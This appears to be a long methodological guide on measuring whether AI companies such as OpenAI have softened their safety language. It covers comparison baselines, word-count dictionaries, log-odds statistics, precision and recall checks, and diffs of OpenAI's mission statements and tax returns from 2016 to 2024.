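| Earlier documents in the same series | Company, genre and usually audience | Renaming, political change, or text moved to another document |
| Earlier documents of the same genre | Habits of format, such as the cautious wording of a prospectus | A different question or occasion |
| Other AI companies at the same dates | Events and vocabulary that affect the whole industry | A softening that all the companies share |
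| Non-company respondents to the same requests | The wording of the request and the political moment | Pressures that only companies face |

Companies publish successive versions of their safety frameworks, so earlier versions in the same series are usually the best starting point for a baseline. For consultation responses, non-company respondents are especially useful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, began its answer to the 2023 request with trust in AI, its ethical deployment and its safe use. Its answer to the 2025 request began by agreeing with the executive order that AI policy should promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The Chamber doesn't develop frontier models, but its answers shifted in much the same way as OpenAI's.

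Even groups that campaign for AI safety adapted their language when writing to the White House. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) first strongly agreed with the White House about American leadership, then warned that today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) promised ways to "deny advantages to adversaries". A researcher who read only the first sentences would think that the safety groups had softened too.

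This is ordinary practice for anyone answering a government request. NTIA (2023) encouraged commenters to match their comments to its questions. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, advised other respondents to read the request carefully and understand what information the government wanted, both in *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) and in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

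The comparison group should contain the same organisations at both dates. Thousands of individuals wrote about copyright in 2025, so the average non-company response changed partly because different people were writing. Just Security names several 2025 respondents that might qualify, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a researcher can check which of them also responded to NTIA.

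Some organisations are too close to the companies to serve as a baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) describes the forum as an industry-supported nonprofit that draws on the expertise of its member firms. If those firms softened their safety language, the forum might soften its own too, and subtracting its change from theirs would then remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

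### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can combine two of these baselines in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the companies changed, measure how much a comparison group changed over the same period, and subtract the second change from the first. The numbers below are invented.

| Safety words per thousand words | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 8.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
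| Non-company respondents | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2.0 |

The companies' rate fell by 4.0. The other respondents answered the same two requests and their rate fell by 2.0, so the researcher attributes 2.0 of the companies' fall to the change of request and the political moment. The remaining 2.0 is the estimate of how much the companies softened their language beyond that.

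This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without any softening specific to the companies, their rate would have fallen by the same amount as everyone else's. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can check whether the two groups moved together across an earlier pair of consultations, before critics complained of softening. If they didn't, there is little reason to expect that they would have between 2023 and 2025.

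The assumption could fail in either direction. A group that exists to campaign for AI safety will probably write about safety whatever the government asks, so its rate of safety language will fall less than a company's would for innocent reasons. That makes the companies look worse. A business lobby may follow the government's wording closely, which makes the companies look better. Comparing the companies with each kind of respondent separately is therefore worthwhile. If the companies' rate fell further than both the campaigners' and the lobbies', the finding is much harder to dismiss.

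The result also depends on whether the researcher compares amounts or proportions. In the table, the non-company respondents kept 60% of their 2023 rate. If the companies had done the same, their rate would have fallen from 8.0 to 4.8. It fell to 4.0, so the unexplained part is 0.8, not 2.0. If the others had gone from 4.0 to 2.0, comparing amounts would still give −2.0, although both groups would have halved their use of safety words. Proportions are often more sensible for word rates, because a group that rarely uses a word can't cut it by much. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the numbers.

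### Drawing conclusions from a few companies

Few companies build frontier models, and fewer still answered both requests. Suppose five did. The researcher subtracts the average change among non-company respondents from each company's change, and all five results are negative.

A sign test gives the probability of this happening by chance. If each company were equally likely to end up above or below zero, the probability of all five ending up below would be (½)⁵, or about 3%. With three companies, it would be (½)³, or 12.5%. Researchers often require a probability below 5%, which three companies can never reach, however large their changes, because the test uses only the direction of each change.

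With only five companies, all of them must decline for the result to be statistically significant. If four decline and one doesn't, the probability of at least four declines by chance is 6/32, or about 19%. These one-sided figures assume that the researcher predicted a decline beforehand. If a rise would also have counted as a finding, the 1/32 probability for five declines becomes 1/16 for five changes in the same direction.

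The test also treats the companies as independent, but they hire one another's staff, read one another's policies and belong to the same trade bodies. If one company drops a phrase and four copy it, the researcher has closer to one observation than five. The problem is worse if the researcher skips the comparison group and tests the raw changes. A request that steers everyone away from safety would push all five companies down together, and the 1/32 would mostly reflect the request.

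Treating each sentence as a separate observation exaggerates the sample size, because the sentences in one document were written by the same people to the same brief. Suppose that 30 of the 200 sentences in a company's 2023 answer mention safety, and 15 of 200 do in 2025. A standard test that assumes the sentences are independent gives about a 2% probability of so large a gap by chance. But one editor could have caused the whole drop by cutting a section on safety.

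Statisticians estimate how much this matters from the number of sentences per document, m, and the correlation between sentences in the same document, ρ:

effective number of sentences = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a modest correlation of 0.05, the 200 sentences in each document contain about as much information as 18 unrelated sentences (200 / (1 + 199 × 0.05)), so the gap is no longer convincing. One document per year is also too little to estimate the correlation. The simplest solution is to calculate one number for each company at each date and treat the company as the unit of the test.

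When a company publishes often, researchers can also test a result against placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. For example, a researcher might claim that a company's blog softened after January 2025 because safety words were rarer in the next six months than in the previous six. The researcher then repeats the comparison around 20 other months in which nothing relevant happened. If four of those months show an equally large drop, then 5 of the 21 dates do, counting the real one, or 24%, and the blog's wording probably just varies a lot. The percentage is only a rough guide, because comparisons around neighbouring months use many of the same posts. The count of "accountability" in OpenAI's two answers was a similar check, using a different word instead of a different date.

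The last precaution is to fix the comparison in advance. With four baselines, three word lists and two possible starting dates, a researcher could make 24 comparisons. If there were no real change and the comparisons were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The comparisons overlap, so the true probability is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A researcher who tries all 24 and publishes the most striking result may be reporting a difference that arose by chance.

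A short dated plan, posted publicly before the counting starts, prevents most of this. It should list the documents, the baseline, the words, how official names will be treated, whether amounts or proportions will be compared, and the predicted direction. But anyone interested in the subject has probably already read OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, and may choose a word list based on what they remember. The researcher can develop the method on those two companies' answers and then test it on responses they have not yet opened.

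## Counting words with keywords and dictionaries

Counting words is the easiest way to test whether a company writes less about safety than it used to. The researcher uses a dictionary, which is a fixed list of words or word stems treated as signs of one concept, and counts how often they appear. Others can easily check the result, because the same dictionary applied to the same texts gives the same count. Running the count takes seconds, so most of the work is choosing the words and finding out how often a match means what the researcher assumed.

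### From a word list to a count

King, Lam and Roberts demonstrated in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* that people are very bad at choosing keywords, and every later result depends on that choice. Someone who knows the 2023 documents best will list the words used in 2023. If the company later switched to "safeguards" or "preparedness", the count will fall for that reason alone. It helps to read a few documents from every year before settling the list, and to ask for suggestions from someone who doubts that the company has softened its language.

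The researcher then groups the forms of each word. Wilfley and colleagues combined "safe", "safety" and "safely" into one concept. A wildcard such as "safe*", which matches anything starting with those four letters, is quicker, but it picks up "safeguard" and misses "unsafe". "Secur*" is worse, because many of its matches in a share prospectus will be "securities". In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), a study of company annual reports, Loughran and McDonald listed the word forms explicitly to avoid such mistakes. They point out that "odds" and "bitters" don't mean the same as "odd" and "bitter".

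Next, a program counts the matches. It should look for longer phrases first, so that "national security" is not also counted as "security". The researcher then divides each count by the number of words in the same cleaned text to get a rate. Some programs discard common words such as "the" and "of" before counting. This shrinks the total and raises every rate, so researchers should report whether they did it.

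The last step is to read a random sample of the matches with a sentence or two on either side. Reading fifty matches takes less than an hour and will usually reveal any serious problem with the list.

### Rates, TF-IDF and log-odds

The basic measure is a rate:

rate per 10,000 words = 10,000 × count / total words

OpenAI's use of "safe" words fell from about 48 per 10,000 words in its 2023 consultation answer (11 in about 2,300 words) to about 12 per 10,000 in its 2025 answer (6 in about 5,000).

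Unless word counts are divided by the total number of words in each text, a comparison mostly shows who wrote more. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. By raw counts, "the", "of" and "and" looked like Republican words because Republicans had talked more.

Rates can also make tiny differences look solid. Monroe and colleagues quote a comparison in which Hillary Clinton used "security" 8.8 times per 10,000 words and Barack Obama used it 6.8 times. In a 3,000-word speech, the difference is about half a word.

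TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives a word more weight if it is common in one document and rare in the others:

TF-IDF = (count / words in the document) × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

This is useful for search engines, because such a word is a good clue to what a document is about, but it works poorly for a study of softening. "Safety", the word the researcher cares about, appears in both of OpenAI's answers, so the second part of the formula is log(2/2), which is zero, and the word gets no weight in either. "Accountability", which comes from the government's question and appears only in the first answer, gets a weight there of 20/2,300 × log 2, or about 0.006. The tutorial *Weighted log odds ratio* gives the general rule that any word found in every document scores zero. "Safety" would almost certainly be such a word in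 a corpus of safety frameworks.

TF-IDF makes more sense for large collections and long word lists. Loughran and McDonald used a version of it on 50,115 annual reports to keep a few very common words from outweighing the rest. In those reports, "loss" appears 1.79 million times and "aggravates" ten times.

For comparing two sets of texts, the weighted log-odds ratio of Monroe and colleagues is a better choice. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. The method compares the odds in the two sets, adds some imaginary text to each so that rare words don't produce extreme results, and divides by a measure of uncertainty:

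δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

variance of δ ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = δ / √variance

Here y is the word's count in each set and n is the total number of words in that set. A is the size of the imaginary text, and a is how often the word would appear in it, estimated from a larger background collection. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics. For OpenAI's answers, the background could be every company's response to both requests.

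Suppose "safe" words appear 20 times per 10,000 words in the background and A is 1,000 words, so a is 2. The 2023 odds are then 13/3,287 and the 2025 odds are 8/5,992. The log of their ratio, δ, is 1.09. Its variance is 1/13 + 1/8, or 0.20, so z is 2.4. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is considered unlikely to be a chance result.

A rare word that appears three times in 2023 and never in 2025 would have an infinite odds ratio without the imaginary text. If its background rate is 1 per 10,000, a is 0.1 and δ is 4.0, far larger than for "safe". But the variance is 10.3, so z is only 1.3, and the word drops down the ranking. In the Senate speeches, the same adjustment replaced odd words such as "bankruptcy" at the top of the lists with words that reflect how each party argues about abortion, with Republicans talking about the baby and Democrats about the woman.

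The score of 2.4 for "safe" is still weaker evidence than it looks. The formula treats every word as independent, but the words in a document aren't independent, and neither are its sentences. The formula also doesn't account for why the two texts differ. With a background rate of 5 per 10,000, "accountability" scores about 3.0, higher than "safe", even though the word came from the government's question.

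Log-odds may be most useful for improving the word list. A researcher can calculate z for every word in the two sets and read the fifty words most strongly associated with the later set, where a replacement for "safety" would show up. With thousands of words, about one in twenty will pass 1.96 by chance, so the top words are candidates to check.

### OpenAI's writing from 2015 to 2025

Wilfley and colleagues have published the fullest count of an AI company's safety vocabulary. They chose OpenAI because it builds frontier models, has used ethics and safety language for years, and keeps a dated public archive. They built a library of 75 concepts and counted each one by year, from December 2015 to July 2025, in 424 web articles and a set of research publications.

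Their table gives annual counts for nine keywords in the web articles. The version below keeps only the last three years and adds the 2025 count scaled to twelve months and each keyword's share of all mentions of the nine.

| Keyword | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July | 2025, scaled to 12 months | Share in 2023, 2024, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 384 | 687 | 322 | 552 | 45%, 51%, 48% |
| risk | 203 | 386 | 199 | 341 | 24%, 28%, 29% |
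| policy | 92 | 122 | 57 | 98 | 11%, 9%, 8% |
| responsible | 50 | 28 | 37 | 63 | 6%, 2%, 5% |
| trustworthy | 32 | 51 | 24 | 41 | 4%, 4%, 4% |
| alignment | 37 | 40 | 18 | 31 | 4%, 3%, 3% |
| benefit humanity | 18 | 18 | 10 | 17 | 2%, 1%, 1% |
| governance | 33 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 4%, 1%, 1% |
| ethics | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 | under 1% each year |
| All nine | 850 | 1,357 | 675 | 1,157 | 100% |

OpenAI's website mentioned "safe" 687 times in 2024 and 322 times in 2025, but the 2025 count stops in July, so it would be wrong to report a 53% fall as evidence of softening. Multiplying the 2025 count by 12/7 gives 552, a fall of about 20%. This estimate depends on the exact cut-off. The corpus includes an article from July 22, and if collection ended that day, the scaled count is 579 and the fall is 16%. Scaling also assumes that OpenAI publishes at a steady pace, and a major launch in the autumn could change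 that pace. The scaled figures support a modest claim, that OpenAI's website mentioned safety somewhat less often per month in 2025 than in 2024.

The share of "safe" among mentions of the nine keywords hardly changed, going from 45% to 51% to 48%, because mentions of the whole group fell by about 15% on the scaled figures. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was replacing "safe" with one of the other eight words, but it doesn't rule out a replacement from outside the table, such as "security".

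A word's share also depends on which other words are in the group. In 2017, "safe" made up 10% of the 161 mentions of the nine words, because "policy" accounted for 143 of them. Most of those 143 had nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, a policy is the program's rule for choosing its next action. Without "policy", the 2017 share of "safe" rises to 89%.

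None of these versions is a rate, because the published table has no word totals. The 2025 count is 47% of the 2024 count, so if OpenAI's articles from January to July 2025 contain 47% as many words as its 2024 articles, the rate did not change. If they contain 40% as many, the rate rose by 17%, and if they contain 60% as many, it fell by 22%. Wilfley and colleagues have released their code, so anyone who collects the articles again could calculate the rates.

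*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, shows how growth in a collection can exaggerate a trend in raw counts. The number of reports that mention AI risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643. Their share of all reports rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%, because the collection also grew. The study marks its 2026 figures as partial.

Neither version of the table supports critics who date the softening from 2023. The scaled 2025 count is 44% above the 2023 count, and OpenAI used "safe" five times as often in seven months of 2025 as in all of 2022. If the site grew fast enough, though, the word could still have become less frequent relative to total words. A comparison with other companies would also help separate a change at OpenAI from a wider trend. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that "facial recognition" had vanished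 from China-affiliated computer science papers after 2018, but use of the term also fell by 53% worldwide.

The tag "Safety" appears to have become more common on OpenAI's news articles while mentions of the word fell. Wilfley and colleagues found 13 articles with the tag from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 11 from the first part of 2025. But OpenAI has changed the tags on old articles, and the tags are a poor guide to an article's wording. Of 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" in July 2025, only 7 used "ethics" in the body.

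### Web articles, publications and some totals that don't match

Wilfley and colleagues found some form of "ethic" in 3.8% of the web articles and 17.2% of the publications. They suggest that academic readers expect at least some mention of ethics, while OpenAI writes about safety instead in its articles for the general public. That may be right, but research papers are also longer, so this gap could appear even if OpenAI wrote about ethics at the same rate in both places. If a writer uses a word once per 10,000 words on average, a 1,000-word post has about a 10% chance of containing it and a 10,000-word paper about a 63% chance. Rates per 10,000 words would show whether OpenAI mentions ethics more often in its publications.

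The paper also gives two sizes for its corpus. The description of the method lists 424 articles and 30 publications, a total of 454 documents, but the keyword comparison across the whole corpus refers to 424 articles and 180 publications, a total of 604. The researchers selected the 30 publications for containing "ethic-".

The meaning of a percentage depends on which publications it covers. Wilfley and colleagues report that 80% of the publications mention ethics three times or fewer, but that figure covers only the 30 that had to mention it at least once to be included. Among all 180, about 97% mention it three times or fewer, and most of those never mention it. The 30 are a reasonable sample for studying how OpenAI uses the word, but a poor one for counting "safety", since papers that discuss ethics may discuss safety more than others do.

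The row for "ethics" has a smaller problem. Its annual counts add up to 16, which is also the number of web articles that contain some form of the word. But Wilfley and colleagues read those articles and found that 11 mention it once and the other 5 two or three times, or at least 21 mentions in total. The row may count articles instead of mentions, or leave out forms such as "ethical". The difference is too small to affect their conclusion that "ethics" is rare, but anyone can quickly check a published table by adding up its rows and comparing the totals with the text.

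### Matches that mean something else

A count of the word "safe" also picks up "safe harbor", the legal term for a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The sentence "Congress should create a safe harbor for AI developers" adds one to the count, although the company is asking for protection from lawsuits. The simplest fix is to remove the phrase before counting.

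"Child safety" is harder to deal with. Mentions of it, such as those in OpenAI's 2024 article about its commitment to child safety, are relevant to a study of harm to users but not to a study of whether companies still worry about catastrophic risks. If a company writes more about children and less about catastrophes, the total count of safety terms can stay the same even though the company is writing about different risks. It is best to count "child safety" separately and report the total with and without it.

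Names of committees and products also inflate counts. Among the phrases behind the rise of "safety" in 2023 and 2024, Wilfley and colleagues list "safety security committee", which is a committee's name after the program removes the "and". An article about who sits on a committee could use the name ten times without describing how the company tests its models. Mentions of "safe" rose from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, then fell to 27 in 2020. OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safety research, in 2019, and its name probably explains part of the spike. Counts can be distorted in a similar way when governments rename institutes.

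Whether to exclude such names depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who wants to know whom a company puts in charge of safety should keep the committee names, but would learn more from reading the documents than from counting words. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read the public safety documents of leading AI companies to examine how the companies establish authority and responsibility.

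Negation can reverse the meaning of a match. Loughran and McDonald ignored a positive word if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" came within the three words before it. Applied to "safety", this rule catches "We no longer require safety tests", where "no" is three words back, but misses "We no longer require external safety tests", where "no" is four words back. It also wrongly discards "This is not only a safety issue". A wider window would catch more real negations but wrongly discard more matches. Many programs make the problem worse by deleting "not" and other common words before counting, so "not safe" becomes "safe".

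The word "security" sometimes replaces "safety" and sometimes has nothing to do with it. Counting every use of "security" as safety language would hide a real fall in safety language, but counting none would make a renamed safety team look like an abandoned one. A researcher can count the two words separately and then sort a sample of the "security" matches by meaning. The strongest sign of substitution is a phrase that reappears in a later document with only that word changed, such as "safety review" becoming "security review".

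### What happened when finance borrowed a word list

Researchers often borrow a word list from another field instead of building their own. Finance researchers, for example, had been measuring how gloomy company reports were with a list of negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which scholars had developed for psychology and sociology. To test how this borrowing affected the results, Loughran and McDonald applied the list to 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008, about 2.5 billion words.

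They judged that 73.8% of the matches were words that are not usually negative in a financial report. Seven words, including "tax", "costs" and "capital", made up more than a quarter of all the matches. "Vice" was also on the list, so each mention of a vice-president counted as negative. Some errors were concentrated in particular industries, which could distort comparisons between them. "Cancer" was among the most common negative words in drug companies' reports, and "mine" accounted for over 25% of the negative matches in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines.

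Loughran and McDonald then built their own list of 2,337 negative words by examining how companies use the words that appeared in at least 5% of the reports. About half of their words were also on the Harvard list. To test both lists, they sorted the reports by their proportion of negative words and looked at each company's share price over the four days from filing. Their own list showed a clear pattern of lower returns for reports with a higher proportion of negative words, while the Harvard list showed no pattern. The correlation between the new list and returns was still weak, at about −0.02.

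Commercial software has had the same problem. Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, estimated that the program Diction misclassifies about 83% of the words it counts as optimistic in annual reports and 70% of those it counts as pessimistic. Diction counted "security" as optimistic, and "not" and "no" made up over 45% of its pessimistic matches.

A general list of negative words would probably work badly on AI companies' statements too. "Attack", "failure", "threat" and "weapon" are ordinary words in a report on safety tests, so a company that tested more and published the results would score as more negative. *Be careful with dictionary-based text analysis* (2011) repeats the standard advice to show that a borrowed list fits the new subject or build a new one, and to validate the list either way.

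Even a good list can go out of date. According to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list have become less negative over time in annual reports. The list's editors also sometimes remove words from a category, and the *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year of each removal. A study that uses the list should therefore name the version.

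Loughran and McDonald also warned that if managers learned which words hurt their share price, they would avoid them. Companies have the opposite incentive with safety language. A company that expects critics to count "safety" can easily add the word to a few blog posts, which is one more reason to read the matching passages.

### Estimating precision and recall by hand

Precision is easy to estimate from a random sample of the matches. Recall takes more work because the researcher also has to read text without matches. *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006) describes a procedure for estimating both, with news coverage of cancer as the example. The version below applies the procedure to sentences, with invented numbers.

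1. Write down what counts as relevant, for example "the company describes a risk from its own models or something it does to reduce one".
2. Run the dictionary. Suppose that it flags 600 sentences out of 10,000.
3. Read a random 150 of the 600. If 120 are relevant, precision is 80%, and the 600 contain about 480 relevant sentences.
4. Read a random 470 of the other 9,400. If 10 are relevant, that is about 2.1%, so the dictionary missed about 200 relevant sentences.
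5. Divide the relevant sentences that it found by all the relevant sentences. Recall is 480/(480 + 200), or about 71%.

The recall figure is uncertain because it rests on only 10 missed sentences. Given normal sampling variation, a count of 10 is consistent with a true average of about 5 to 18, which would put recall between 57% and 83%. Reading more unflagged sentences narrows the range. The missed sentences also show which words to add.

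The coders should not see the year of a sentence, because anyone who expects softening may be stricter with the later documents. The test sentences should not have been used to build the list. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about AI, reports a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 85.5% on 297 posts. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had improved their list after studying its mistakes in a pilot, apparently on the same posts. They also report the precision of each keyword, which is a useful practice. Matches for "ChatGPT" were correct 48 times out of 48, and matches for "AI" 69 times out of 78.

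Dictionaries can work well when the subject has a settled vocabulary. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a dictionary for spotting talk of wages and jobs had a precision of 89% and a recall of 97% against human consensus labels on 600 examples. One of the human annotators had a recall of 91% against the same labels. According to the study, however, changes in how staff write their summaries could make the dictionary less accurate.

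For a study of softening, such changes are the main danger, so the researcher needs separate estimates for each period. The corrected number of relevant sentences is:

corrected count = matches × precision / recall

A dictionary might find 400 matches in both 2023 and 2025, with a recall of 80% in each year. If precision fell from 90% to 60% because the company set up a safety committee and kept naming it, the corrected count would fall by a third, from 450 to 300, even though the raw count stayed the same.

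Matches can also fall when a company's safety language has not become rarer. Suppose they fall from 400 to 300 and precision stays at 90%, but recall drops from 80% to 60% because the company has started writing "safeguards", which isn't in the dictionary. Corrected for precision and recall, both counts are 450, so the 25% fall in matches comes entirely from the gap in the dictionary.

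## Comparing successive versions of a document

When a company revises a document and both versions survive, a researcher can compare them with a diff, which lists every insertion and deletion. This includes changes to words that a dictionary would miss because nobody thought to list them. A diff doesn't show which changes matter, so most of the work is judging them afterward.

### How a diff works

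A diff program splits both versions into units, usually lines, words or sentences. It then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of units that appears in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It treats those units as unchanged and marks everything else in the old version as deleted and everything else in the new version as inserted.

Suppose "We will pause training" becomes "We may pause some training". The program fills in a table with the old words down the side and the new words along the top. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the old and new words up to that row and column. If the cell's two words match, its value is one more than the value diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values directly above and directly to the left. Cells outside the table count as zero.

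| | We | may | pause | some | training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| will | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pause | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom right corner means that the versions share three words in order. To find out which, the program works back from that corner. It keeps "training", marks "some" as inserted, keeps "pause", marks "may" as inserted and "will" as deleted, and keeps "We":

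We (−will) (+may) pause (+some) training

Two versions of a text can have more than one longest common subsequence. If "safe and secure" becomes "secure and safe", the longest common subsequence is a single word, which can be any of the three. A program that keeps "safe" reports no deletion of that word, while one that keeps "and" reports that "safe" was deleted and inserted again. Anyone who counts deletions of "safe" should therefore subtract the insertions.

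### Moved, reformatted and rewritten text

A basic diff treats a moved paragraph as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. The researcher can search for each deleted passage among the inserted ones and then in the company's other documents.

Reformatting makes unchanged text look edited in a diff. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 has "OpenAI's mission" with an apostrophe and puts "AI" in quotation marks. The 2023 return has neither, and some of its hyphens are a different character, so a strict diff would show several edits to a mission statement that hadn't changed. Intellispect, a website that republishes tax filings, prints the 2021 statement in capitals, which would make almost every word look new. Before running a diff, the researcher should make a working copy of each version with the same capitalisation, punctuation and line breaks.

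Full rewrites are harder. A word diff of two unrelated paragraphs matches scattered uses of "the" and "to" and produces a result that nobody can read. Sentence alignment works better:

1. Split both versions into sentences.
2. Score the similarity of every old sentence to every new one.
3. Pair the sentences that match best, wherever they appear, if their score is above a chosen level.
4. Run a word diff within each pair, and list the unpaired sentences as possible removals or additions.

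OpenAI's statements of principle show how matching sentences by shared words can miss a close match. OpenAI's Charter, from 2018, sets out a mission and several commitments. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission but replaces almost everything around it. One simple score divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the number that appear in either. The two mission sentences share 10 of 29 words, a score of 0.34, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the match, even though the newer sentence only shortens the older one by leaving out a definition.

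The Charter also commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no such pledge in the new document. In the nearest sentence, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. That sentence shares 6 of 50 words with the old pledge, a score of 0.12, and five of the six are words like "to" and "with". An alignment program would leave both sentences unpaired, so a person would have to decide whether one had replaced the other.

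Even then, the pledge may not have been withdrawn. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. A diff shows what was withdrawn only if the second document replaces the first, and OpenAI had left both published.

### OpenAI's mission statement, edit by edit

OpenAI's tax returns are a simpler case because the organisation answers the same question about its mission each year. Willison's version history of the answers shows five edits between 2016 and 2024.

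In 2018 OpenAI deleted a sentence about building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In 2020 it shortened "benefit humanity as a whole" to "benefit humanity" and changed "We think" to "OpenAI believes".

The 2021 edit went much further. OpenAI replaced its goal "to advance digital intelligence" with a mission "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and changed "most likely to benefit humanity" to "benefits humanity". It had wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", but now meant to "develop and responsibly deploy" that technology itself.

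OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement in 2022, describing its aim as building AI "that safely benefits humanity", and did not change the statement in 2023. For 2024 it replaced the whole text with one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." This removed "safely", which had appeared in two returns, and "safe AI technology", which had appeared in all eight earlier returns. It also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

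Gioino writes in Fortune that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but the article's list shows it only for 2022 and 2023. Every earlier filing did mention safe AI in some form. The headline refers to six changes, but the article lists six versions, with five changes between them. When the list is copied as plain text, deleted and new words run together, so the 2024 entry still appears to contain "safely".

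OpenAI also edited parts of the form other than the mission statement. In its description of its 2022 work, OpenAI wrote that its related organisations were legally bound to pursue its mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", free of profit incentives. In the 2023 return, it kept the statement that they were legally bound to the mission but cut the part about safety and profit, although a history of the mission field shows no change that year.

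The shortened sentence about being legally bound reappears in the 2024 return. A diff of the two returns would show it as unchanged, even though the mission it refers to no longer mentions safety. Researchers therefore need to check the definitions and cross-references a sentence relies on, as well as its wording.

The 2024 return still refers to safety. In its description of the year's work, OpenAI explains that it formed a safety committee because of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity", the phrase it had just dropped from the mission. That description contains 11 words beginning with "safe", up from 3 the year before, though it is also longer. A word count of the whole form would show safety becoming more prominent. But the phrase has not simply moved, because the description covers one year's work, while the mission field covers the organisation's purpose.

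### What the 2024 edit shows

In a post arguing for a change to its corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) said that the new wording serves the same goal. The post is dated December 27, 2024, almost eleven months before Altman signed the 2024 return, and it describes a rephrasing that OpenAI dates to 2019. It explains the new wording but not the decision to use it in the tax return.

The sentence is older than 2019. OpenAI's Charter has the same wording, apart from a definition of AGI in the middle. The page has no date, but on April 10, 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the Charter as new. OpenAI could have edited the page since, and an archived copy would show whether it did. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, also used similar wording eight days after the article, telling a House hearing that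 the company's goal was to ensure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity".

OpenAI worded its mission in two ways on the same page of its tax return for 2020. The mission field mentioned safe AI technology, but the description of its work gave the mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity", without the word "safe". The 2021 return has the same mismatch.

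The mission sentence in the 2024 edit doesn't mention safety, but OpenAI had already been using that sentence for more than seven years, including years when critics thought OpenAI took safety more seriously. This weakens the argument that the edit reflects new priorities.

But OpenAI used to follow its mission statement with a promise about safety. In the Charter, the next sentence says that OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, it ended the sentence stating its mission with "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The 2024 tax return gives the mission alone. The edit therefore removed safety language from the return, but it is unclear why OpenAI made it then.

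The timing gives critics some support. The return covers 2024, but Altman signed it on November 17, 2025, the month after OpenAI agreed its new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The form already uses the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, treats the edit as a signal that profit now ranks above the safety of OpenAI's products. But a lawyer could equally have replaced an old text with the standard one while updating the paperwork, which would produce the same diff.

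Ebrahim also argues that it will be harder to hold the boards of the foundation and the for-profit company accountable for safety, because neither organization's mission now explicitly mentions it. This argument doesn't depend on motives, and it holds however old the sentence is, because what matters is the text a regulator can point to today. Willison notes that the US tax authority can use the mission field to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission.

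Ebrahim lists separate safety terms in the restructuring agreement. A committee of the foundation's board may be able to halt a product release, and the for-profit's board must consider only the mission, not the company's finances, on safety and security questions. The committee's power gives safety some protection whatever the mission says, but the second term protects safety only as far as the mission does, and a board could argue for a long time about what "benefits all of humanity" requires. Ebrahim adds that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

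### Measuring the size of a change

With hundreds of document pairs, a researcher needs a number to decide which to read first. Edit distance is the smallest number of operations that turns one text into the other. If the only operations are inserting and deleting a word, it follows directly from the diff:

edit distance = words in old text + words in new text − 2 × length of longest common subsequence

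Some programs also count replacing one word with another as a single operation, which gives a lower figure.

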